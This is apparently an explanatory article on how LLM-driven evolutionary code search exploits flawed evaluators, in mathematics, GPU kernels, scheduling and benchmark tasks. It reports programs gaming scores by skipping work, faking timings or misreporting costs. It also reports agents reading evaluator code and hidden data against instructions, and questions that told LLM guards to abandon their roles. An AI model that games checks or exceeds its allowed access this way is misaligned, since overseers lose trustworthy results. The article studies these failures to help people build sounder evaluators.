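### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, while an evaluator can test only some of them. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

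f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at each of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A grid ten times as fine would reject it, but −sin²(100πx) would pass that grid. A search that can see or infer where the grid points lie may keep finding functions that misbehave between them. Georgiev and colleagues call such an evaluator a "leaky verifier", and they name the replacement of a condition like positivity by a check at separate points as one source of the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

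Their first problem in the project went wrong in a similar way. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, which they measured by computing areas under curves. Mathematicians had already proved that the quantity cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, so it received impossibly high scores.

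As a remedy, they suggest allowing only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The area under such a function is the sum of each height times the width, so there is no estimate to exploit. They did not try this on the same problem, but the approach had worked on several closely related ones, where AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds.

Rounding can also make an evaluator unreliable. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a value slightly below zero may be computed as zero or above. In a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, the evaluator had to find the last point at which a candidate function changed sign. The researchers experimented with a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded numbers and could let invalid candidates pass, and with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a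 related problem about packing spheres in many dimensions, they needed extra precision and exact fractions to get a usable verifier.

Sometimes restricting the candidates is enough. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may meet only at an enormous distance, where small rounding errors matter a great deal, so Georgiev and colleagues required all contacts to lie within a cube with sides 100 long. In a problem about points and lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the evaluator could decide exactly whether a point lay on a line. However, some arrangements of points and lines cannot be drawn on a whole-number grid, and the search could no longer find them.

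### A score better than the proven optimum

Georgiev and colleagues' clearest example of a faulty score comes from a problem about triangles in networks. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network can contain, given its share of all possible connections. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which is a curve. The researchers tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve without being told what the problem was.

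Each candidate produced 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network as a point, with its share of connections on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make this area as small as possible. The area soon fell below that under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

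The evaluator's mistake was to join the points with straight lines. A very large network can have half of all possible connections and no triangles, or two thirds of the connections and two ninths of the triangles. The line between these two points gives a triangle share of 0.111 at a connection share of 7/12, but by Razborov's formula, every large network with that share of connections has a triangle share of at least 0.119. The true curve bulges above the line, so the evaluator was giving credit for networks that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of these bulges as it could. All 100 networks were valid, and an oracle that checked each one separately would have approved them all.

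To repair the score, the researchers used two facts about the true curve C. Removing connections cannot create triangles, and adding a few connections can create only a limited number. In symbols, for any two shares ρ ≤ ρ′,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

From each point the evaluator now draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve must lie below all of these lines, so the area beneath them cannot be smaller than the true area. In the example above, the height at 7/12 is now scored as 0.222, the lower of the two values that the lines allow. This is far too high, but an error in this direction cannot make the area too small, and AlphaEvolve can reduce it only by supplying real networks in between. With this score the search converged to the correct curve.

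The same principle can protect a score when nobody knows the optimum. In a three-dimensional version of the "moving sofa" problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control, so the researchers divided the object into small cells and counted only those certain to stay inside the corridor for the whole journey. By this count, the best object has a volume of at least 1.81, which is less than 2% below their estimate of its actual volume, 1.84.

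An inflated score is much harder to recognize without a known optimum. The triangle score was visibly wrong because it could be compared with Razborov's curve, and the cache scores because they could be compared with the uncompressed score of 95.7. If the cache policies had kept 30% of the tokens instead of 12%, their scores might have looked like an ordinary improvement.

### When the evaluator contains an LLM

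Two of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments used cheap LLMs inside the evaluator. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to evaluate the function at a point, or pay more to ask a simple question of an LLM that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. The best programs became good at getting the LLM to accidentally reveal the function. The researchers then restricted the LLM to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped it from giving the function away, but the cheap model often answered incorrectly, which made the score noisy.

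The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, who answer truthfully or falsely according to different rules, and three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. The score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that logically guarantees $110, but it earned only $83 on average because the convoluted questions confused the LLMs playing the guards. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording, then wrote questions that told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully. The last of these earned the full $110.

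The evaluator marked down a correct solution to the puzzle and gave its highest score to a program that avoided the puzzle. Running each arrangement many more times would have made each program's average more precise but would not have changed their order. If the guards had been a few lines of ordinary code that applied the rules, the first strategy would have scored $110 at once. But such code could not have understood questions in everyday English, which was the point of the experiment.

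### What users of AlphaEvolve report

These cases come from researchers who knew AlphaEvolve well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 outside mathematicians used it over three months, in more than 2,300 experiments, and reports that programs frequently exploited the evaluator. One participant's program defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so an evaluator checking the list's length would get whatever value the program returned. Other programs returned an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluator to give an undeserved high score.

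AlphaEvolve's developers had collected many common exploits, and the version the mathematicians used had an LLM check each new evaluator for them before the search began. This check caught common mistakes, but new exploits still emerged during the runs. One participant said that in many cases when a search seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to start with a short run, look at what the best programs had produced, fix the evaluator and start again. They relied mainly on the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects, since the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

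Closing a gap can be hard even for an expert who sees it. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible, and asked about giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, to guide the search. But the participant pointed out that, for this problem, slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing them all. A search that collects partial credit may end with a near miss that contains no useful idea. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, to keep complete solutions ahead. Another participant kept a separate record of the best score with no violations, which is simpler and does not depend on choosing the right penalty size.

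### Speed as the score

Speed is easy to measure and many users want it, but a program can often run faster by skipping some of its work, as an evolved transaction scheduler in the next section did. An evaluator that rewards speed therefore needs an oracle that detects any skipped work. Code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, shows how hard this is.

A program that runs on a GPU is called a *kernel*. A typical evaluator compares the candidate's outputs with a trusted original's on a few random inputs, as AlphaEvolve's did for FlashAttention, and then times the candidate. The outputs do not have to match exactly, because computers round after each step and a faster kernel may add the same numbers in a different order. Even in ordinary Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The usual rule accepts an output a in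 place of the correct value b if

|a − b| ≤ α + β|b|,

where α is the absolute tolerance and β the relative one.

If α is larger than the correct outputs, a kernel that computes nothing and returns only zeros will pass. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. With 10,000 entries, the average share is 0.0001, and for typical random inputs even the largest is below 0.01, so the all-zero kernel passes if α is 0.01. Testing a million more random inputs of the same kind would not expose the flaw, but a tolerance suited to the size of the outputs would expose it on the first input.

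KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025, became the standard benchmark for LLM-written kernels. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a machine learning library. It originally compared outputs on five random inputs, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01. Each task used inputs of one fixed size, so a kernel could pass without working for any other size.

Some tasks had a different weakness. One reduces each row of a table to its largest value and then subtracts the row's average. The row now contains a single number, which equals its own average, so the result is always zero. A kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros is correct on every input, so no oracle could reject it. But its speed-up is not evidence that the LLM can write fast kernels, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

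Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran into several of these problems with the AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. The system used LLMs and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Sakana said the kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Within days, outside programmers tested the published kernels and found that one listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower.

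Sakana confirmed that a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company also found exploits of the benchmark tasks themselves. It strengthened the evaluator and said that it would revise its paper and results. Some of the kernels may have been correct, but the headline speed-ups were unreliable because the search had favoured the kernels with the highest measured speed, and some of the highest measurements came from exploits.

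Lange, Sun and colleagues at the company followed this up later in 2025 with robust-kbench, which they presented as a benchmark with fewer loopholes. It tests kernels under more varied conditions and includes the backward pass, which is needed for training, as well as the forward pass. Their system also asks LLMs to look for errors in a kernel before running it on the GPU. Varied conditions help catch kernels that work for only one kind of input, but do not by themselves ensure that the timing is correct.

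Timing needs its own checks because a program can hand a task to the GPU and continue before the GPU has finished. If the evaluator stops the clock as soon as the task is handed over, it records only the time the handover took. The oracle may then check the output after the GPU has finished and find it correct, so the candidate passes every comparison even though its recorded speed is too high.

Hardware limits provide a safeguard here, much as the proven optimum did for the triangle problem. A kernel that has to read three gigabytes from GPU memory at no more than three terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. If the evaluator reports a tenth of that, either the kernel skipped some of the reading or the clock is wrong. This check works even when the exploit is unknown, but it cannot detect a false speed-up that stays within the hardware limit.

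## How repeated search selects rare flaws

An exploit may be so rare that someone could read a hundred of an LLM's programs without finding one. A search can still end with it, because it tries thousands of programs and keeps the one with the highest score. If each candidate independently has probability q of being a high-scoring exploit, the chance that N candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

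If each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an exploit, a search of ten candidates will include one about 1% of the time, and a search of 1,000 will include one 63% of the time. For the nearly 6,000 programs in Klarna's search, the chance would be over 99%. If programs with the exploit outscore all the others, the search will select one whenever it occurs, so in a search that large, a flaw in 0.1% of candidates would almost certainly reach the user.

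If each candidate has a probability q of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, a search needs about 3/q candidates for a 95% chance of finding an exploit. Similarly, it takes about 3/e random tests to have a 95% chance of catching a program that fails on a fraction e of inputs. At FunSearch's scale of a million candidates, a probability of one in 300,000 is enough for that 95% chance. The formula is only a rough guide within a single evolutionary run, because the programs descend from one another and so aren't independent. It fits separate runs better.

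### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the program with the highest score causes problems even when no program exploits the evaluator. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average, because they tend to choose an option whose value they overestimated.

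*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example and gives a short proof. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options the average is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. The proof compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's averages zero or more.

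Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining each one with prior knowledge of the likely value. In program search, it is often simpler to score the winner again on fresh inputs. This removes the luck from its score but does not help against an exploit, which inflates the score every time.

The damage also depends on how large the rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated choosing the best of up to 65,536 options, where each score was the sum of a true value and an independent error. When the errors were normally distributed, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of options grew. When they followed the Lévy distribution, which produces enormous values fairly often, the winner's true value never rose much above the average option's. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that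 choosing the best of n avoids the severe form of this failure if the chance of an extreme score falls fast enough. An exploit that scores several times as much as any legitimate program can make extreme scores much more common than this condition allows.

### Sampling until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a simpler search, in which an LLM writes programs for a task until one passes the tests. Many researchers hoped this method would let weak models match strong ones. The paper shows that incorrect programs that pass the tests limit the method's accuracy, however many programs the model writes.

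Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, later gave an exact formula. Let a be the chance that a program is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the user picks at random among the passing programs, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the chance of getting a correct program approaches a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct. In Stroebl and colleagues' figures for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the model was right 13% of the time on harder tasks, and about a quarter of its wrong programs passed. So a is 0.13, s is about 0.35, and the limit is 37%. With one attempt, the user gets a correct program 13% of the time and a wrong one 22% of the time. With unlimited attempts, those rates rise to 37% and 63%.

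More attempts may therefore do more harm than good if a wrong program has serious consequences. The same model was right 87% of the time on easier tasks, so a failed first program raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second failure raises it to 97%. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the user should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models plotted.

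Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. They also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often, which Iyengar confirmed. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If 90% of a model's programs are correct and 31% of its wrong ones pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If another model's programs are correct only 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong ones pass, about 31% of its passing programs are wrong.

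Evolutionary search usually keeps the highest-scoring program instead of a random passing one. Iyengar shows that the chance of success then approaches the share of correct programs among those with the highest score, which may be higher or lower than a/s. On a set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest score from a combined set of automatic judges gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that an LLM judge accepted. On a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge's verdict. If the highest-scoring programs are all exploits, the chance of success approaches zero, even if 99.9% of accepted programs are sound.

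### A scheduler that left out 297 of 300 transactions

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search strategy during a run. Each system ran 40 times on each task, for 200 iterations per run, with gpt-5-mini as the LLM.

One task was to order database transactions so that they all finish as soon as possible. The evaluator gave each program three workloads of 100 transactions and computed

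score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan),

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. The validity check only tested that the program's output was a rearrangement of the transactions it contained. A list with a single transaction passes this check, because it is a rearrangement of itself. Nothing in the evaluator checked that all 100 transactions were there, and leaving some out shortens the makespan.

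| System | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

The more transactions a program left out, the higher it scored. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each workload. The flaw in OpenEvolve's was less obvious, because it completed two workloads and left out about 45 transactions from the third. It scored only 13% higher than EvoX's, a gap that could easily have passed for a real improvement.

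The workloads were random, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run. This corrected for the optimizer's curse, in which the highest score is partly due to luck, but left both exploits in place.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit. If someone picks k of these runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

1 − (40 − k)(39 − k) / (40 × 39).

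The chance that a random sample of the 40 runs includes at least one of the two that found the exploit is 5% for one run, 14.6% for three and 44% for ten. According to Oved and colleagues, papers usually report one run and sometimes up to three, so a typical study would probably have missed the exploit. Two in 40 is a rough estimate of the underlying rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 17%, which puts the chance of finding the exploit in ten new runs between 6% and 84%.

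The exploit also distorted the average scores. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. But if both exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

The same researchers corrected the comparison a month later in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They re-ran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. Before this check, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best from independent sampling, in which the LLM writes each program from the task description alone. Afterwards, it was 1.02 times. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04, which moved EvoX from last place to slightly ahead of the other two.

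Across all three systems, the best program left out transactions in three of 120 runs. With a different LLM, gemini-2.5-flash, it did so in none of 118 runs. This is only weak evidence that Gemini is less prone to the exploit, because even if its rate were also three in 120, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no exploits in 118 runs.

### How an exploit spreads

In an evolutionary search, a program that scores high through an exploit is likely to become a parent. The LLM then receives its code as an example of success and may keep the exploit in the next program while changing something else. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, Oved and colleagues found the same exploit in all of the top 69 distinct programs, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

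How quickly this happens depends partly on the rule for choosing parents. The table below gives the chance that an exploit is chosen as the next parent from a population of 40 programs if the other 39 each score 4,386. The last column uses a more extreme score because exploits in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments scored over ten billion on a task where the best valid score was about 2.64.

| Rule for choosing a parent | Exploit scores 21,277 | Exploit scores 10 billion |
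|---|---|---|
| Every program has an equal chance | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Draw two at random and take the better one | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Choose from the top fifth 70% of the time | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Chance proportional to score | 11% | over 99.9% |
| FunSearch's exponential rule with T = 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Always take the best program | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rules use only the order of the scores, so an exploit gains nothing by scoring ten billion instead of 21,277. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) cites findings that, in ordinary genetic algorithms, the fourth rule favours the best candidates less than ranking or tournaments do. That may hold when scores are close together, but not when one program's score is hugely inflated.

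A gentler selection rule only delays the spread. If children always inherit the exploit and each generation replaces the whole population, drawing two candidates and keeping the one with the higher score raises the exploit's expected share from 2.5% to 56% in five generations and 96% in seven. The *takeover time* is how long a best candidate needs to fill the population through selection alone. A longer takeover time lets other candidates survive longer (*On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms*, 2008). That gives sound programs more time to improve, but it also slows the spread of real improvements, because the rule selects only by score.

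Dividing the population into islands can also slow an exploit, depending on how often and how widely programs move between them. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) notes that the largest number of steps between any two islands is a good indication of how long a program takes to reach them all. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands in a ring and copied the best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs. No island is more than two steps from any other, so an exploit could reach all five after two rounds of copying. Each island held at most five programs, so its top fifth was a single program. If the selection rule applies within each island, an exploit that ranked first would supply 70% of the parents there.

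FunSearch's islands do not exchange programs in this way, but its resets can spread an exploit. An island with the highest-scoring exploit survives every reset, and FunSearch may use its best program to restart a discarded island. With ten islands, one affected island would become about two after the first reset, four after the second and eight after the third. Nearly all would probably have the exploit by the fourth reset, at most 16 hours after the first island acquired it.

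Keeping runs completely separate stops an exploit from spreading between populations. The two AdaEvolve runs that exploited the evaluator, for example, did not affect the other 38. But the user picks the highest-scoring program across all the runs, so they will still choose one that uses the exploit.

Another option is to prevent inheritance by always starting from the original program. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tested this and got lower scores than when it gave better programs a higher chance of becoming parents. But the loss may be small on many tasks. When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed exploits, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its advantage was larger with gemini-2.5-flash, reaching 59% on one task. Independent sampling still selects the highest-scoring program, and it generates about six times as many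 programs for the same number of tokens, so rare exploits have more chances to occur even though they cannot spread.

Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, has a second agent review each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of new programs. This should stop exploits that the agent recognizes from spreading. In circle-packing experiments with the stronger of two models, however, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the review. Exploits in the population evidently did not prevent the search from finding good valid programs there, although each condition had only two runs.

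The search can also lose sound programs when an exploit takes over, as happened to the valid cache policy in Poudel and colleagues' long run.

None of these studies measured how the selection rule or the arrangement of islands affects the spread of an exploit. *ShinkaEvolve* compared selection rules only by the scores they reached. The theory of takeover times suggests which settings should slow the spread, but it leaves out mutation. When an LLM mutates programs, it may remove an exploit from one or reinvent it in another.

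### Using search to find evaluator flaws

A wide search can also help people improve the evaluator. Oved and colleagues argue that their 40 runs tested the benchmark as well as the systems, since a study with one to three runs would probably not have revealed the missing check. The flaw would then have remained for the next user with a larger budget to run into. The repair was simple because the evaluator only had to count the scheduled transactions.

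Finding the flaw still requires someone to examine the winning programs. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an exploit found by manual inspection in Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres. Gemini 3.5 Flash had written a program that searched the running code for the evaluator's own functions and tried to use them to compare candidate answers and return the best. Legitimate programs scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a filter is easy to add, but it would also discard a real breakthrough, and it misses exploits with modest scores. A limit of 1.5 times the best legitimate score would have caught AdaEvolve's transaction scheduler but not OpenEvolve's.

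Oved and colleagues found another Cloudcast flaw that was harder to detect. The evaluator calculated a plan's cost from prices in the program's own output, so a program could deliver all the data and still understate the cost. A rerun gave the same false cost. The researchers caught the flaw by comparing the prices in the output with those of the actual network.

Repairing the evaluator does not remove exploits already in the population. In three transaction-scheduling runs, all the top stored programs were exploits, so Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs from their corrected comparison. They recommend recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completes, so that anyone who later finds a flaw can identify the affected programs without rerunning them.

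## How often evolved programs exploit or overfit their evaluators

In three of 120 runs, the winning transaction scheduler left some transactions out of its schedule. Oved and colleagues also checked the winning programs for their other four tasks, which were produced with the same LLM and three search systems. Programs that skipped work or misreported their results won between zero and 18% of runs, depending on the task.

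PRISM, a task in which programs assign requests to the servers that run an LLM, had the highest rate. In 22 of 120 runs, the top-scoring program failed a check on how many requests it had answered. The evaluator accepted a program that answered only 2% of them. The logs recorded this share for every program, so the researchers could exclude the failures before comparing the search systems. Without that filter, all three systems could have ended with such a program as their overall winner.

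For Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the researchers could re-run 113 of the 120 winners. Two delivered no data and two reported false prices. The researchers found no such winners in 120 runs of circle packing or in 120 runs of the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evaluators for these two tasks check the answer itself, for example by rejecting any point outside the triangle. Finding no cases in 120 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

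Since the LLM and the search systems stayed the same, most of this variation must come from the tasks and their evaluators. Changing the LLM also changed which exploits appeared in the winning programs. With gemini-2.5-flash, every winning scheduler placed all its transactions, but three winning Cloudcast programs reported false prices.

### Circle packing with a coding agent

The scores of over ten billion that Ishibashi and colleagues got with their system, Vesper, also came from circle packing. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and maximize the sum of their radii. Vesper reached these scores when gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs and nothing screened out exploits.

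Simple geometry shows that they are impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. The score therefore cannot exceed

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The researchers discarded scores above 3 afterwards.

Oved and colleagues may have found no exploits in their circle-packing winners because they used a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, and their evaluator checked the output. Vesper also differs in giving each agent a working copy of the project that includes the evaluation code. It is unclear from the two studies which of these differences mattered most.

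In other runs, Vesper's reviewing agent flagged an average of 26 programs out of 338, or 7.8%. When the agents writing the programs could also search a database of earlier attempts, the reviewing agent flagged 92 of 568, or 16.6%. The database may have helped exploits spread, but with only two runs per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

These percentages count suspected rather than confirmed exploits. The reviewing agent used a cheaper model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts by hand. The agent may have flagged sound programs and missed subtle exploits. The impossible scores prove that some programs exploited the evaluator, but not how many.

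The reviewer flagged none of the roughly 376 programs written by gpt-5.1-codex-mini. At the larger model's rate of 7.8%, it would have flagged about 29. Because gpt-5.1-codex-mini was reviewing its own work, it may have missed something. But the top scores in the unreviewed runs, 2.63598 and 2.63586, were also possible, so there were no hugely inflated scores to find. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. Their results fit that conclusion but cover only two models on one task.

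Ishibashi and colleagues also say that reviewing improved the larger model's results, but their table does not support this. Without the database, review made no difference to the best valid score. With the database, that score was 2.63110 with review and 2.63599 without. The smaller model did worse with review in both comparisons. They attribute this to the tokens spent on reviewing, but with review the model still produced 92–97% as many programs as without it, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

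### Contest programs on private tests

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting on programming contests. The study collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering 16 tasks, five LLMs and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA (which has an LLM write lessons from earlier attempts).

Ten of the tasks came from AtCoder's heuristic contests, where competitors try to get the highest score they can and no program is expected to find a perfect answer. The search used public test cases, and the researchers then scored the programs on the private cases that AtCoder uses for judging. For 30 run-problem pairs, they compared the starting program with the one that had the best public score at the end.

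Of the 30 with better public scores, nine also improved on the private cases, nine got worse and 12 stayed the same. The researchers measured performance in AtCoder rating points, which depend on how a program would have placed against human competitors, so a small improvement may not register.

Six of the nine losses were small, between 1 and 69 points, and a loss of one or three points is hardly evidence of overfitting. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Counting only losses above 200 points lowers the rate from 30% to 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 27%. There were also three large gains, of 1,606, 1,735 and 2,194 points.

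Pelleriti and colleagues report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their summary counts show three: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7. Their more detailed list contains 35 results, compared with 30 in the summary, and by that list only EvoX and OpenEvolve reach 30%. Each framework has so few results that a single one can change the ranking.

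The change in score seems to depend more on the problem than on the framework. On one problem, three of the four frameworks lost points. On another, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. A loss that large could mean that the program fails completely on some private cases rather than doing slightly worse on all of them, but the scores alone do not show the cause.

One possible cause is that much of the search consists of adjusting numbers, which was the most common kind of edit in the 121 runs. In a separate test, the researchers took 36 programs from partway through runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimization method, using only 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. The tuned program did at least as well as the run's final winner in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two.

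Tuning constants is harmless in a packing problem, because the score is the goal. In a contest, constants tuned to the public cases may not work well on the private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues did not test whether tuning caused the losses on the private cases.

### An audit that found few exploits

Evolved programs do not always exploit a poorly protected evaluator. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, built a system in which an LLM agent runs each island and can do its own experiments before submitting a program. They compared it with a version that could not run experiments and with OpenEvolve. The two tasks were packing items into bins as they arrive and choosing which waiting job a factory machine should do next. They ran each system five times on each task with each of three LLMs, for a total of 90 runs.

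The programs ran without a sandbox, so nothing in the operating system stopped them from reading the evaluator or its hidden test cases. When a program failed, the LLM could receive the full error message, and the messages from 120 of the 131 failed evaluations showed where the evaluator was stored. Peng and colleagues searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for cheating and reviewed every suspicious item by hand. They found no program or experiment that had used the exposed location or read a file outside its own directory.

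In two runs, agents used error messages to get information out of the evaluator. One program simulated about 150 packing rules on its own test cases and reported their ranking. The other returned its internal counters. Neither revealed hidden data.

In three experiments, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases from the scores, for example by testing different starting values for the random number generator. All three attempts failed. One agent thought it had succeeded, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched the hidden ones, close to the roughly 1.2% expected from guessing among 81 possible sizes.

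No hidden data leaked in 90 runs, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%. All three LLMs were cheap "Flash" models, and stronger ones might behave differently.

Programs made more such attempts in a second experiment, where the task was to find the equation behind a set of measurements. The version without experiments was not supposed to see the data. In one run, an error message revealed the evaluator's location, and later programs found the data file, analysed it and returned the results in error messages. An important constant found this way then spread to the other two islands. Programs in six other runs looked for data files without success.

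The equation from that run may well have been right, since the full version of the system received the same data openly. But the leak made the comparison between the two versions unfair, so Peng and colleagues shortened the error messages, blocked file access in submitted programs and repeated the runs. Agents still tried to extract information in six of the 12 new runs and 14 of 3,988 submissions, but none obtained any data.

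The task may explain why agents looked for data more often here. For bin packing and job scheduling, the instructions described how the test cases were generated, so agents with the experiment tool could generate their own. An agent looking for an unknown equation cannot generate the measurements it needs. Even with access to the data, an agent in one run of the full version searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and tried to load it, despite instructions to stay in its own directory.

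Some searches have to show the model the expected answers. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well an LLM can improve another agent's harness, and the improving model is allowed to read the expected answers to work out why the agent failed. It could then copy those answers into the harness. The researchers had an LLM audit the full record of every run, scored affected trials zero and published a corrected result for one model, MiniMax M3.

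### How well the winners did on new cases

Peng and colleagues also tested their winning programs on new cases. For job scheduling, they measured delay relative to an existing rule, so 1 means equally good and lower is better. The starting program scored 1.648. For the nine combinations of system and LLM, the winning programs averaged between 0.82 and 0.98 on the cases used in the search. On new cases, eight of the nine averages were slightly worse, by at most 0.024. On average, scores worsened by 0.013, less than 2% of the improvement over the starting program.

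The optimizer's curse predicts this small disappointment. The test was mild, though, because the new cases came from the same five factory scenarios. According to *EoH-S* (2025), evolved rules that do well on most training cases often fail on problems of a different size or type. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) likewise considers it clear that a rule evolved with an LLM will specialize in the kind of problem used in the search. In an example from *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), evolved policies for using spare cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time, collapsed when the pattern of available machines changed.

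Four of Peng and colleagues' 90 winning programs had a different weakness. They tuned themselves for a limited time whenever they were loaded, so their behaviour depended on how busy the computer was. When the researchers scored them again, only one score changed, by less than 0.001. The effect could be larger on a much slower machine.

### Search as a way to repair errors

Evolution can also make LLM-written programs more correct. Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models-Generated Code*, used an LLM only to write the starting programs. Their system then applied *genetic improvement*, mutating and recombining pieces of this code for 100 generations. It ranked programs by the number of tests they failed and broke ties by how far their answers were from the right ones.

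The study covered 25 programming problems and four older models, including GPT-4. For each model, it excluded the problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts, which left 44 problem-model pairs. Evolution significantly improved the code for 50–75% of each model's remaining problems. On a problem about predicting snow depth, ChatGPT's programs typically passed 4% of the held-out tests before evolution and 75% afterwards.

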